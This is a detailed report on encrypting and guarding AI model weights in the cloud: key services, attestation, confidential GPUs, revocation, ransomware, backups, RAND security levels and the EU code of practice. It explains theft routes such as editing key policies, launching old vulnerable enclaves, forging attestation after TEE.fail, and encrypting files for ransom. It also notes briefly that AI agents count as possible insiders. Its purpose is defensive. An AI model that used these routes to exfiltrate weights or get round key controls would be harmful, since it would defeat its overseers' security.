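If the released key is the one that wraps all 400 data keys, the server can unwrap them without the vault. An intruder who copies the key from the server can do the same, and can also decrypt any later checkpoint that the company encrypts under that key. HSMs normally prevent this kind of copying. The company can limit the damage by using a new exportable key for each version of the model.

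Microsoft's sample policy requires only that the server have a genuine AMD processor with memory protection and be a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine. An intruder who can start such a machine under the right identity could run any software on it and still receive the key. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* says a policy can also require a particular application, and a company protecting weights should use that option. The company can also mark the policy as immutable, which Microsoft's sample doesn't do, so that nobody can loosen it later. Each change to the approved software would then require a new key.

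| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the evidence | The KMS | Google's attestation service, or Intel's | Microsoft's attestation service, or a compatible one |
| Where the company lists approved software | Key policy | Conditions on a pool of outside identities | Release policy of the key |
| What the server receives | A data key, encrypted for that server | Credentials that can use the root key | The protected key, encrypted for that server |
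| A likely mistake | Another statement or grant allows decryption without evidence | The conditions don't exclude debug images | The policy checks the type of machine but not the software |

The entry for other attestation services on Azure comes from Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, which allows any service that issues tokens in the expected format.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

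Protection has to cover the GPUs as well as the processor and main memory, because the weights are sent to the GPUs and stay there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. The first uses a GPU with its own protections, such as Nvidia's H100. The protected virtual machine encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them. The GPU also turns off its debugging features and provides its own signed evidence. The second attaches an ordinary GPU to the protected virtual machine and relies on the hypervisor to keep everyone else from accessing the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight", because the weights cross from the processor to the GPU unencrypted.

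AWS seems to use the second approach for its attested servers, since it treats the whole virtual machine as the protected area. These servers can include GPUs and other AI chips, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DEV Community's summary of an AWS talk.

Sources disagree on whether the weights are encrypted in the memory of a GPU with built-in protection. Asad and Grunseid say they are. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that access controls, not encryption, protect that memory, which fits their finding that calculations on the GPU run at almost exactly normal speed.

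The 2 TB of weights don't fit in the GPU memory of any single confidential machine on Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists two types of confidential machine with GPUs. Each has a single GPU, and customers can't join the machines into clusters. The larger GPU has 96 GB of memory, so the weights would need at least 21 of them. Google's own AI chips, TPUs, don't work with confidential machines.

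Nvidia supports confidential computing across several GPUs in one server, but eight B200s have only about 1.5 TB of usable memory in total. Eight of the newer B300s have about 2.3 TB, which is enough. Yin and Wang ran programs on two B300s together inside a protected machine but couldn't test all eight because of a software fault. They also found that the tenant can't verify the software that controls the connections between the GPUs and so has to trust the provider with it.

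### What confidential computing costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1 percent to nearly 60 percent. The table shows the loss in throughput, which is the amount of text a server produces in a given time.

| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two models at fixed request rates | One H100 | 15 and 17 percent |
| Yin and Wang, requests arriving at a modest fixed rate | One B300 | 1 percent |
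| Yin and Wang, continuous generation with default settings | One B300 | 13 to 28 percent |
| Yin and Wang, the model GLM-4.7-Flash at different loads | One B300 | 23 to 59 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured serving | One to eight B200s | 1 to 3 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid, unsuitable software or settings | B200s | 30 to 40 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13 percent |

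The first row comes from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which tested machines on Google Cloud. The paper reports larger figures, 17.7 and 21.1 percent, because it divides the difference by the lower speed. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by 22 percent for one model and 28 percent for the other.

The GPU's calculations barely slow down. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication, because everything that passes between the processor and the GPU must be encrypted, and each transfer has a fixed overhead. Programs that exchange many small messages with the GPU therefore slow down the most. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200, where the slowdown shrank as the server handled longer inputs and more requests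 at once.

Software can avoid much of this slowdown. Popular serving programs try to overlap transfers, but a protected GPU handles them one after another, so the attempt only adds work. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, turning off overlapping raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. Asad and Grunseid also reduced the slowdown by bundling commands. In a simulated model, a protected GPU was 2.4 times slower than an unprotected one when each step's 181 commands were sent separately, but 4 percent slower when they were sent as one recorded batch.

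Loading the weights can take a long time. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63 GB model with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they designed for protected GPUs. At the same rates, loading 2 TB through one GPU would take about two and a half hours with the standard loader and about four and a half minutes with theirs.

The lowest figures come from well-tuned systems, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology's success. Still, they made each comparison on the same machine, with the protection on and off. A service that needs 1,000 servers would need about 30 more at a 3 percent loss and about 200 more at 17 percent, so an AI company has good reason to pay for the tuning.

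### The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs

*Confidential Inference Systems* describes a reference design for protecting weights in this way, but does not say that Anthropic runs its models on it. The design assumes an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the storage bucket and the rest of the server.

The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that fetches the encrypted weights, gets the key through an exchange like the one above, and runs the model. It contains no secrets, so the company can let outsiders inspect it. It can communicate only through one narrow channel to the host, and it must use the weights only to run the model. Because the loader doesn't depend on a particular model, the company can approve one version and keep using it for new models.

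Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

- The cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient and can check evidence without extra software. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's login for the AWS account can find the encrypted weights and their key, then gain access with "a simple policy edit".
- A key service on the company's own machine removes that risk. The company then has to build it securely, protect its network connection and check attestation documents correctly, which is easy to get wrong.
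- A key service inside the TEE creates the key there and never lets it out. It has the same engineering problems, and some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep a key. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this option.

The policy edit in the first case is easy because the attacker's login controls both the weights and the key. A separate key account, with different administrators, would make the attacker break into a second account before editing the policy. The paper's objection still applies to anyone who controls the key account.

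One suggestion in the design is to keep the key service offline for especially dangerous models and connect it only when a server needs to load the weights. This would suit the archived models in the example better than a service that starts 20 servers a day. Under the design, the company also destroys unencrypted copies after preparing a model for the system, since an attacker would otherwise target them.

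### Flaws in the approved software

Attestation proves which software a server started with, but not that the software is safe, and an inference server processes requests from untrusted users. If a flaw in the serving program lets a customer's request run code, the attacker's code runs inside the TEE, on a server that has legitimately passed every check.

AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a server's measurements describe its state at start-up, so a later change shows up only after a restart, and only if it survives the restart. A workload intruder who alters a running program in memory can therefore keep requesting data keys with valid evidence.

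Removing unnecessary software helps because every extra library gives attackers another possible way to get in. Confidential Space removes unnecessary software from the operating system, but Google Cloud leaves the customer to review the container, including any third-party code in it. Serving a large model requires a lot of third-party code, including GPU drivers, mathematical libraries and often Python. A better arrangement would run the network-facing parts outside the TEE and keep inside only the parts that handle the weights, though those would still have to process customers' text.

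An attacker can use an old version of the serving program to get the keys if the key policy still accepts it. Suppose the company finds a serious bug in the program, releases a corrected image and adds the new measurement to the key policy, but leaves the old measurement there so that running servers can restart. An attacker with WeightLoader's credential and the right to start servers can launch the old image, exploit the bug and have the KMS release the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The company has to remove the old measurement as soon as it has replaced the old servers.

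The protective layers below the company's software have flaws too. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Release notes* (2026) reported a vulnerability in the firmware behind Intel TDX, the technology that isolates Google's confidential H100 machines, and said work on it was under way.

### Who controls the list of approved measurements

In the exchange above, anybody who can add a measurement to $M$ can have the keys released to software of their choice. On AWS the list is part of the key policy, so KeyCustodian controls it and could also delete the condition. Attestation therefore doesn't reduce the power of a key account's managers, and the company still has to protect them as carefully as before.

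It also gives similar power to whoever builds the software. An attacker who takes over the build system can insert code that sends out the weights, and the company will then measure the altered image and approve it. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic addresses this with reproducible builds, in which two people or teams separately compile the same reviewed source code and check that the results match exactly. An attacker would then have to alter both builds in the same way or get the malicious code past the reviewers.

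A company that changes its serving program every day has to approve a new measurement every day, and will be tempted to let its deployment system edit the key policy automatically. Anyone who takes over that system can then approve their own software. Using a small loader that rarely changes avoids much of this problem, because two people can review each new version and approve its measurement by hand.

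### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Everything above relies on hardware that protects the secrets it holds and signs only true statements. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm showed that a person with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work. The researchers used equipment that cost under 1,000 dollars to observe the traffic between the processor and its memory in current Intel and AMD servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around 170,000 dollars.

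Researchers extracted a secret key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. The key is used in signing attestation evidence, so they could then forge evidence for software running with no protection. Because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's evidence, they also passed its checks while running programs outside the protected area. On AMD servers, they recovered secret keys from inside a protected virtual machine, even with AMD's newest defence switched on. According to SecurityWeek, two similar attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

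The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says its products still aren't meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. When the work came out, The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

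The attack doesn't help someone who has only broken into the storage account, and an intruder who has broken into the workload over the internet can't physically open the company's server. But the attack doesn't have to take place in the company's data centre. An attacker could extract a signing key from their own server and use it to forge evidence elsewhere. A key service that accepts evidence from any genuine Intel processor would then release data keys to the attacker if they also had a valid credential.

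Chuang and colleagues recommend that key services check where a machine is, or accept only specific processors that the customer knows are in a secure place. This advice matters most to a company that builds its own key service. On Google Cloud, the evidence also needs a signature from a component that Google certifies, which a privately run server wouldn't have.

Neither precaution helps much against a provider insider with access to machines on the approved list. Customers often buy confidential computing to avoid having to trust the provider, but they still have to trust it to control who can touch the servers.

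## Revoking keys, losing them and being locked out

KeyCustodian, the role that manages the company's root key, can send a single request that stops every new server from loading the weights. The company would want to do this during a break-in. But an attacker or a careless engineer who sends the same request starts shutting down the company's service, and anyone who permanently destroys the key in effect destroys all 400 files.

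### Shutting off the key

If an alarm suggests that somebody has stolen WeightLoader's credential and is downloading the weights, KeyCustodian could remove WeightLoader from the key policy, which stops only that role, or disable the key, which stops everyone. If the root key is in an external key store, the company can also disconnect the store or switch off its proxy. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* calls disabling a safe alternative to deletion because the customer can easily undo it. The sample key policy for AWS lets KeyCustodian disable the key but not delete it, although KeyCustodian could add that permission.

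Rotating the key, which means giving it new key material, wouldn't stop a thief's decryption requests from succeeding. AWS keeps the old material and still decrypts with it. On Google Cloud, an old version of a key can decrypt for as long as it stays enabled.

On AWS, disabling a key takes effect almost immediately. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* says a disabled key version typically stays usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Permission changes on Google Cloud take effect within seconds, according to *Destroy and restore key versions*, so in an emergency the company should also remove the service agent's permission on the key.

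Disabling the key blocks only future requests to unwrap data keys. Anything that already has a data key or the plaintext keeps working.

| What the company or the thief already has | How long it works after the shut-off |
|---|---|
| A bucket-level key that S3 has cached | A few minutes, until it expires |
| An encrypted disk attached to a server | Until somebody detaches it |
| A server with the weights in memory | Until somebody stops it |
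| A key that Azure has released to a server | Until the server erases it |
| A data key that a thief has copied | Indefinitely |

AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that an encrypted disk's data key stays in special hardware on the host machine while the disk is attached. So disabling the root key has no effect on the disk until somebody detaches it and tries to attach it again, which fails. AWS notes that a disk in continuous use can go for months without another call to the KMS.

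To take a model out of service, the company has to stop the servers as well as disable the key. Google Cloud can shut down a virtual machine automatically when its key is revoked, but the setting is off by default. It presumably applies to the key for the machine's disks, so a company that encrypts its weights before upload would have to revoke the disk key as well as the key for the weights.

If the intruder is on an inference server, disabling the key first may do more harm than good. The intruder can keep copying the weights from memory, while the company can't start clean servers to replace the compromised one. The company should stop the server or block its outgoing traffic before disabling the key.

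### When revocation defeats a thief

Changing or revoking a key does not protect weights that a thief has already copied in plaintext. How much an emergency shut-off can protect depends on how the company encrypts its files.

With server-side encryption on S3, a thief with WeightLoader's credential has to download each file through S3. At 10 gigabits per second, a 5 GB file takes four seconds. If the company disables the key after ten minutes and the change takes another minute to spread, the thief gets about 165 of the 400 files. Those files aren't a working model, but they may still be worth something.

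With client-side encryption, the thief can get all 400 data keys unwrapped in the first 100 seconds and download the ciphertext afterwards, so disabling the key after ten minutes doesn't stop the theft. The company has to cut off the thief's access to the files instead, so its emergency plan should cover both the bucket and the key.

Revocation works best against an intruder who has copied encrypted files but hasn't had any data keys unwrapped, such as an administrator intruder in a storage account that holds client-side encrypted weights. With the key disabled, that intruder has 2 TB of useless data. But the company needs its own weights, and if it enables the key again, the stolen copy is one stolen login away from being readable. It can close that gap for good:

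1. It narrows the old key's policy to one trusted role outside the storage account.
2. That role decrypts the weights and encrypts them again with new data keys, wrapped under a new root key.
3. The company checks that its servers can load the new files.
4. It disables the old root key and schedules its deletion.

Once $R$ no longer exists anywhere, nobody can recover $k_i$ from the thief's copy of $E_R(k_i)$.

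Using new data keys in step 2 is worth the extra hour. It requires moving 2 TB twice, whereas keeping the old data keys and wrapping them again under the new root key would take only 400 small requests. But if the company kept the old keys, a thief who already had a copy of the encrypted weights and later managed to get those keys unwrapped could open that copy without another large download that the company might notice.

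Crypto-shredding means deliberately making encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. It suits retired models because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups the company has forgotten. With an external key, the company can do this without the cloud provider's help. AWS describes any ciphertext left in its systems as effectively shredded once the customer permanently withdraws the external key.

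### Waiting periods before a key is gone

Because deleting a key can destroy any amount of data, all three providers delay the deletion so that the customer can cancel it. Nobody can use the key during the delay, so requesting deletion also works as an immediate shut-off.

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default delay | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Range | 7 to 30 days | 1 to 120 days | 7 to 90 days |
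| When the customer chooses the delay | When scheduling the deletion | When creating the key | When creating the vault |
| Main exception | None for a whole key, but customers can remove imported key material early | Import-only keys can have no delay | Without purge protection, a permitted user can delete the key at once |

The third row matters if the person deleting the key is an attacker. On AWS, an attacker who controls the key's management can set the deletion delay to seven days. Google Cloud's *Key version states* explains that nobody can change the delay there after the key is created. An organisation can also set a minimum delay for all its Google Cloud keys.

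Azure calls its delay soft delete. Permanent deletion takes a second step, purging, which needs its own permission. A setting called purge protection blocks purging until the delay has passed. It is off by default, but Azure Storage requires it for any vault whose keys it uses to encrypt files. Once it is on, nobody can override it, including Microsoft. Deleting a whole vault also deletes its role assignments, so after recovering the vault, the company has to recreate them before Azure Storage can unwrap any keys.

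The waiting period before a key is deleted helps only if somebody notices the pending deletion in time. AWS lets customers set an alarm for any attempt to use a key that is awaiting deletion. A service that starts 20 servers a day would set it off within hours, but months may pass before anyone tries to load an archived model. For archives, the company needs an alarm on the deletion request itself, sent to someone other than the key's managers. Google Cloud advises customers with a quarterly job to disable its key first, and to delete the key only after the job has finished without it.

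The delays also slow crypto-shredding. AWS takes at least a week to delete a key, and Google Cloud says key material can remain in its systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction. With Google's default delay, that is up to 75 days after the request.

None of this protects a key in the company's own key manager. If somebody deletes the external key there, AWS can't restore it, and the company may or may not be able to, depending on its key manager and backups. The key held by AWS has a waiting period, but because of double encryption the company needs both keys. On Google Cloud, if Cloud KMS created the external key and someone destroys it through Google, Google waits for the normal delay to pass before sending the destruction request to the external key manager. Someone who deletes the key directly in that manager skips the delay.

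### Ransom through the provider's own encryption

In January 2025, the security company Halcyon reported that an attacker it named Codefinger was using S3's own encryption to lock companies out of their S3 files. Its report, *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), describes two victims. The attacker used leaked AWS credentials that could read and write files, and had S3 re-encrypt the files with a key the attacker supplied in the request. AWS logged only a fingerprint of the key, which can't be used to decrypt the files. The attacker scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left a note asking for payment in Bitcoin.

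AWS confirmed the pattern in *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects*. It said its automatic defences had already stopped a high percentage of attempts, but that it couldn't reliably tell an attacker with valid credentials from a customer. It advised customers who didn't use request-supplied keys to block them. In April 2026, AWS made blocking the default for new buckets and many existing ones. A commentator at the Cloud Security Alliance welcomed the change but added that the attack had never been common.

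The new default stops a thief who can only read and write files, but not an intruder with administrator access, because AWS says anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can turn the feature back on. An organisation-wide ban would prevent this.

A separate key account only partly protects the weights from ransomware. If they are encrypted under a KMS key that the intruder can't use, S3 won't decrypt them for the intruder, who therefore can't have S3 re-encrypt them under another key. But S3 treats client-side encrypted files as ordinary data, so an intruder can encrypt them again under a second key without being able to read the weights. An intruder can also delete the files, however they are encrypted. Trend Micro's *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware* describes copying the data and deleting the originals as one of the likelier forms of attack, partly because it's so simple.

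Trend Micro, a security company, also examined whether attackers could use other kinds of keys for extortion. An ordinary KMS key in the attacker's own account would work poorly, because the seven-day minimum wait before deletion gives AWS time to recover it. Imported key material and external key stores suit an attacker better, since AWS can't recover those keys. Trend Micro had seen neither used in a real attack. It suggests a rule that stops S3 from using either type of key. A company that keeps its own root key in an external store would need an exception for that key.

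Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a similar attack on Azure, against a large company with several subsidiaries. The attackers found an account with the highest administrative role and no second login check, and used it to take ownership of all the Azure subscriptions they could reach. They copied the data out, then began deleting the originals and their backups. Some files survived because policies forbade changes to stored data. The attackers removed some of those policies, used a new key to encrypt the data that was still protected, and then deleted the key. Soft delete made the key recoverable, so this last step failed. The attackers still had the copied data, and demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

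Soft delete worked because the key was in the victim's tenant. Datadog Security Labs' *Holding blobs for ransom* (2026) points out that an attacker could keep the key in their own tenant, using the same cross-tenant feature that lets an AI company separate its keys from its files. Azure's protections would then benefit the attacker, as the key's owner. An attacker could lock weights of any size this way, because the root key of an Azure storage account wraps only one small key. Datadog knew of no real attack of this kind. It recommends an alert for any encryption setting that points to a vault in an unfamiliar tenant.

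The best protection against all these attacks is a second copy of the files, kept where the intruder can't alter it. S3 can keep old versions of each file, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) notes that victims who had turned this on could restore their data. An administrator can delete old versions too, so the company should keep the second copy in another account.

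### Backup keys and the extra way in

A second copy of the files is no use if the company has lost the only key to both. The options for backing up a key depend on where it is:

- Nobody can export a standard AWS root key, so the company relies on AWS to preserve it.
- If the company imported the key material, it can import it again after deleting it. But once somebody has deleted the KMS key itself, the saved material is worthless for the weights, because AWS ties each ciphertext to the original key.
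- A backup of an external key protects against a failure of the company's key manager. It doesn't protect against the deletion of the KMS key on AWS's side.
- Backups of a CloudHSM cluster contain its keys, and may still contain one after the company has deleted it from the cluster. To shred data for certain, the company has to find and delete those backups as well.

With client-side encryption, the company can wrap each data key twice, once under the root key $R$ and once under a backup key $B$, and store both $E_R(k_i)$ and $E_B(k_i)$. If $B$ is a key pair, the uploading program needs only the public half, and the private half can stay offline in a safe.

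Opening the safe requires no permission from the KMS and leaves no entry in its log. The key policy, the proxy's rules and attestation can't stop a thief who has $B$ and the ciphertext. RAND's strictest security levels rule out key recovery.

Some rough numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that in a given year the company has a 1 percent chance of losing any one key, and a thief has a 0.1 percent chance of getting it. If these events are independent, the chances are as follows:

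| Arrangement | Company loses every way to decrypt | Thief gets a way to decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Working key only | 1% | 0.1% |
| Working key and one complete backup | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Working key, and a backup split into three pieces of which any two rebuild it | 0.0003% | 0.1003% |

The third row gives each piece the same chances of loss and theft as a complete key. A complete backup makes loss a hundred times less likely but doubles the risk of theft. Splitting the backup removes nearly all of that extra risk, because a thief has to find two pieces. The weak point is the assumption that each piece is lost or stolen independently. Two pieces in one engineer's password vault are as easy to steal as one, as LastPass found with its separately stored secrets.

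For most AI companies, a split backup of the key seems worth having for the model in use, because losing the weights could mean repeating a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars. Having no backup key may be better for an old model that the company would be content never to run again.

### When the key service is unreachable

An outage of the KMS or the company's external key manager has the same effect as an emergency shut-off. Inference servers that have already loaded the weights keep running, but new ones can't start. The company in the example starts 20 servers a day, so a six-hour outage would delay about five. That is tolerable unless traffic is rising or servers are crashing.

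Engineers can easily make a key outage worse by restarting a faulty server. Restarting is a normal first step, but during an outage it removes a working copy of the weights from service, and the server can't load another. The company should block automatic restarts and updates until the key service is back. If it uses an external key store, it also has to find any faults in its own proxy or network, and AWS strongly recommends alarms that show early signs of trouble.

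If the key is permanently lost, the running servers may hold the last readable copy of the weights. An administrator could copy the weights from a server's disk or memory and encrypt them under a new key, as long as the servers have not been switched off. Confidential computing would prevent this, so a company that uses it has more reason to keep a backup key.

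## What security frameworks and AI companies ask of weight-encryption keys

A company can compare its key arrangement with the five security levels for model weights in RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. Each level keeps the measures from the levels below and adds those a company would probably need against a stronger class of attacker. RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its 2026 report on training techniques still uses them and adds a parallel scale for know-how, so a company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

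| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks of keys | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption | Any cloud's default encryption |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 256-bit encryption, all keys in a key management system, and authentication to use them | A KMS key in any account, with hardware login keys for staff and attestation for servers |
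| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keys on devices that no other organisation shares | A CloudHSM cluster or the company's own HSM, with client-side encryption |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A key that trusted hardware generates and never releases | A key service inside the trusted hardware, if that hardware resists physical attack |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | No ordinary cloud KMS |

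None of these clauses calls for a separate key account or an external key store, but some of RAND's other measures come close to requiring one.

### Levels 1 and 2: what default encryption already covers

Ordinary cloud storage satisfies the level 1 clause, which RAND labels "best effort", because all three clouds encrypt stored files with 256-bit keys by default. The longer keys at level 2 add little practical protection, since a thief testing a trillion keys per second would need about $10^{19}$ years to try every 128-bit key.

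At level 2, RAND gives Google's Keystore as an example of a suitable key management system, so a KMS key in the same account as the files is good enough. But RAND also wants users to authenticate before they can use a decryption key, for instance with a password or a hardware device, so that the protection goes "beyond just programmatic access control".

A key policy is programmatic access control. Nobody is there to type a password when an inference server starts, so the KMS checks the server's role instead. With server-side encryption on Google Cloud or Azure, the person or server reading the weights doesn't need permission on the key. A company could meet the aim of the clause by requiring a hardware login key from every person who can take on a permitted role, and attestation from every server.

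Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A company could therefore reach Level 2 with one account and one administrator who controls both the files and the key.

### Level 3 and shared HSMs

At RAND's level 3, a device that stores weights or their encryption keys must not also run less secure applications. RAND specifically rules out "devices shared with other organizations, as is common in cloud providers".

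Read literally, this excludes the standard AWS KMS, Google's shared Cloud HSM and Azure Key Vault Premium, because their customers share HSMs. It may also exclude Google's single-tenant HSM, which reserves only sections of a device for one customer. An AWS CloudHSM cluster and an HSM in the company's own building both qualify. Azure Managed HSM gives each customer its own cluster, but the company should ask whether other customers' clusters run on the same physical devices.

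A dedicated HSM protects only the root key. With server-side encryption, the plaintext data keys still pass through the storage service's machines, which serve many customers. RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at this level, and a storage service that decrypts the files has that access. Client-side encryption solves both problems, but the provider still stores the ciphertext on disks shared among its customers, and RAND makes no exception for encrypted copies.

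The argument for the strict reading is that a flaw in a shared device could expose one customer's secrets to another. This risk is smaller for an HSM than for an ordinary server, because customers can't run their own programs on a shared HSM. A dedicated HSM also doesn't protect against an intruder in the storage account. RAND's experts disagreed about the details of level 3, and a company could reasonably argue that a well-run shared HSM is good enough.

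The company in the example would benefit more from another level 3 measure. RAND calls for at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule, and it includes configuration files that affect security, such as a key policy. KeyCustodian can rewrite the key policy with a single request, so the company falls short of this measure whichever HSM it rents.

### Whether two accounts make two layers

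RAND also requires two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A layer is independent if it should hold even when an attacker has completely defeated the others. A separate key account counts as an independent layer on any cloud if the weights are encrypted client-side, because reading them then requires access to both accounts. With server-side encryption, it counts only on AWS, and only if the key policy leaves out the storage account.

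This assumes the accounts share no administrators, including at the top of the organisation. It also applies only to stored files, so an intruder on an inference server gets past both layers.

### Level 4 and keys that never leave the hardware

At level 4, a TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights and must keep it inside. The TEE may run only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's answers.

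Attested servers rented from AWS, Google Cloud and Azure do not satisfy this clause, no matter how strictly the key service checks their attestation evidence, because the root key exists outside the TEE.

Attestation leaves whoever controls the key policy with power over the key. RAND's rule would remove that power, because if the key exists only inside the TEE, an attacker has no key policy to edit.

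However, the rule is hard to follow for a service that keeps adding servers. If each of the 20 servers that the company starts in a day generated its own key, another system with access to the weights would have to encrypt a 2 TB copy for each one, or 40 TB a day. A running server could instead check a new server's evidence and send it the key directly, so that the key moved only between TEEs. Whether this counts as keeping the key within the TEE is open to interpretation, and the key could be lost if every server stopped at once.

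RAND also wants the TEE to withstand physical attacks, and noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs did not. The TEE.fail attack has since shown that the TEEs on current Intel and AMD processors don't either. A company that rents today's confidential servers therefore can't fully meet level 4, wherever it keeps its keys. Releasing keys after attestation is still a large improvement on a key policy alone, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step.

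Against a workload intruder, who needs no key, RAND wants hardware at level 4, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to restrict all data leaving the protected area to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent a year. For 2 TB of weights, this is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, so copying them in full would take 20 years.

### Level 5 and keys that nobody can recover

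At level 5, data must be unrecoverable if the company loses its key. This rules out a backup key, even one split into three pieces. It also conflicts with features that customers of cloud key services get automatically. AWS Support can restore access to a key when its managers are locked out, and all three providers delay deletion so customers can change their minds. Azure Managed HSM has a security domain for recovering keys.

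Encryption keys matter less at level 5. For models in use, RAND wants the weights kept inside HSM-like devices that can run a model but can't output its weights. It wants other copies kept on a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and said that no company could reach level 5. RAND also specifies an enclosure at "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", presumably by mistake, since that standard has only four levels.

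### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to secure them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduces a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they comply. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

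The rules on keys are in that chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Signatories agree to protect unreleased weights in several ways:

- They encrypt the weights in transport and storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security, and store the keys securely on a TPM.
- They decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents when the power goes off.
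- They use attested TEEs "as appropriate".
- They keep a register of every device and location where the weights are stored.

The TPM clause doesn't suit cloud key services well. A TPM belongs to one machine, but the root key in the example has to work for every server that loads the weights, and cloud providers usually keep such keys in HSMs. Azure's Secure Key Release comes closest to meeting the clause because it encrypts the released key for the server's own TPM.

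Companies can depart from the listed measures if they achieve the clause's objective another way, by preventing unauthorised access to the weights during transport and at rest. It is easy to argue that an HSM meets this objective, but harder to argue that server-side encryption on Google Cloud or Azure does, because it decrypts the files for anyone with permission to read them.

The clause about memory affects inference servers that save decrypted files to disk to restart faster. A company might argue that an encrypted disk satisfies the clause, but every program on the server could still read the files.

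Each signatory decides which attackers to defend against, but must include insiders and capable outside groups. The code describes those groups as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to 1 million euros, a threat close to RAND's level 3. It also counts AI models as possible insiders. An AI agent that manages the storage account has the same powers as an intruder with administrator access, so the company has the same reasons to leave it out of the key policy.

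Signatories describe their security measures in a report to the EU's AI Office, where they have to justify any substitutes and explain how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office may learn where a company keeps its keys, but the public may not, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only when necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that from August 2, 2026, the Commission could request information, demand access to models or recall them.

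The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Its definition of theft covers any unauthorised transfer of weights out of secure storage and makes no exception for encrypted copies, so an intruder who copied ciphertext but never obtained a key could still trigger a report.

### State disclosure laws

US states have mainly relied on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

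New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time.

### What AI companies have published about their keys

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the California law and the EU code, OpenAI says it currently encrypts unreleased weights at rest and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logs. It doesn't say where it keeps the keys, who can change the rules for them, or whether changing those rules needs more than one person's approval. OpenAI calls its list of measures non-exhaustive, so the omission isn't evidence either way.

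OpenAI is more specific about its customers' data. Business customers can encrypt their content at OpenAI with a root key in their own AWS, Google Cloud or Azure account. OpenAI generates the data key, and the customer's KMS manages the key that protects it. As in the example, OpenAI holds the data and the customer runs the key account. OpenAI can clearly build such a system, but that doesn't mean it protects its own weights this way.

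Anthropic's most detailed publication on keys is its 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, which presents a design rather than actual practice. Google Cloud has described its default encryption and Keystore at length, but only for customers' content, not for the weights of Google's own models.

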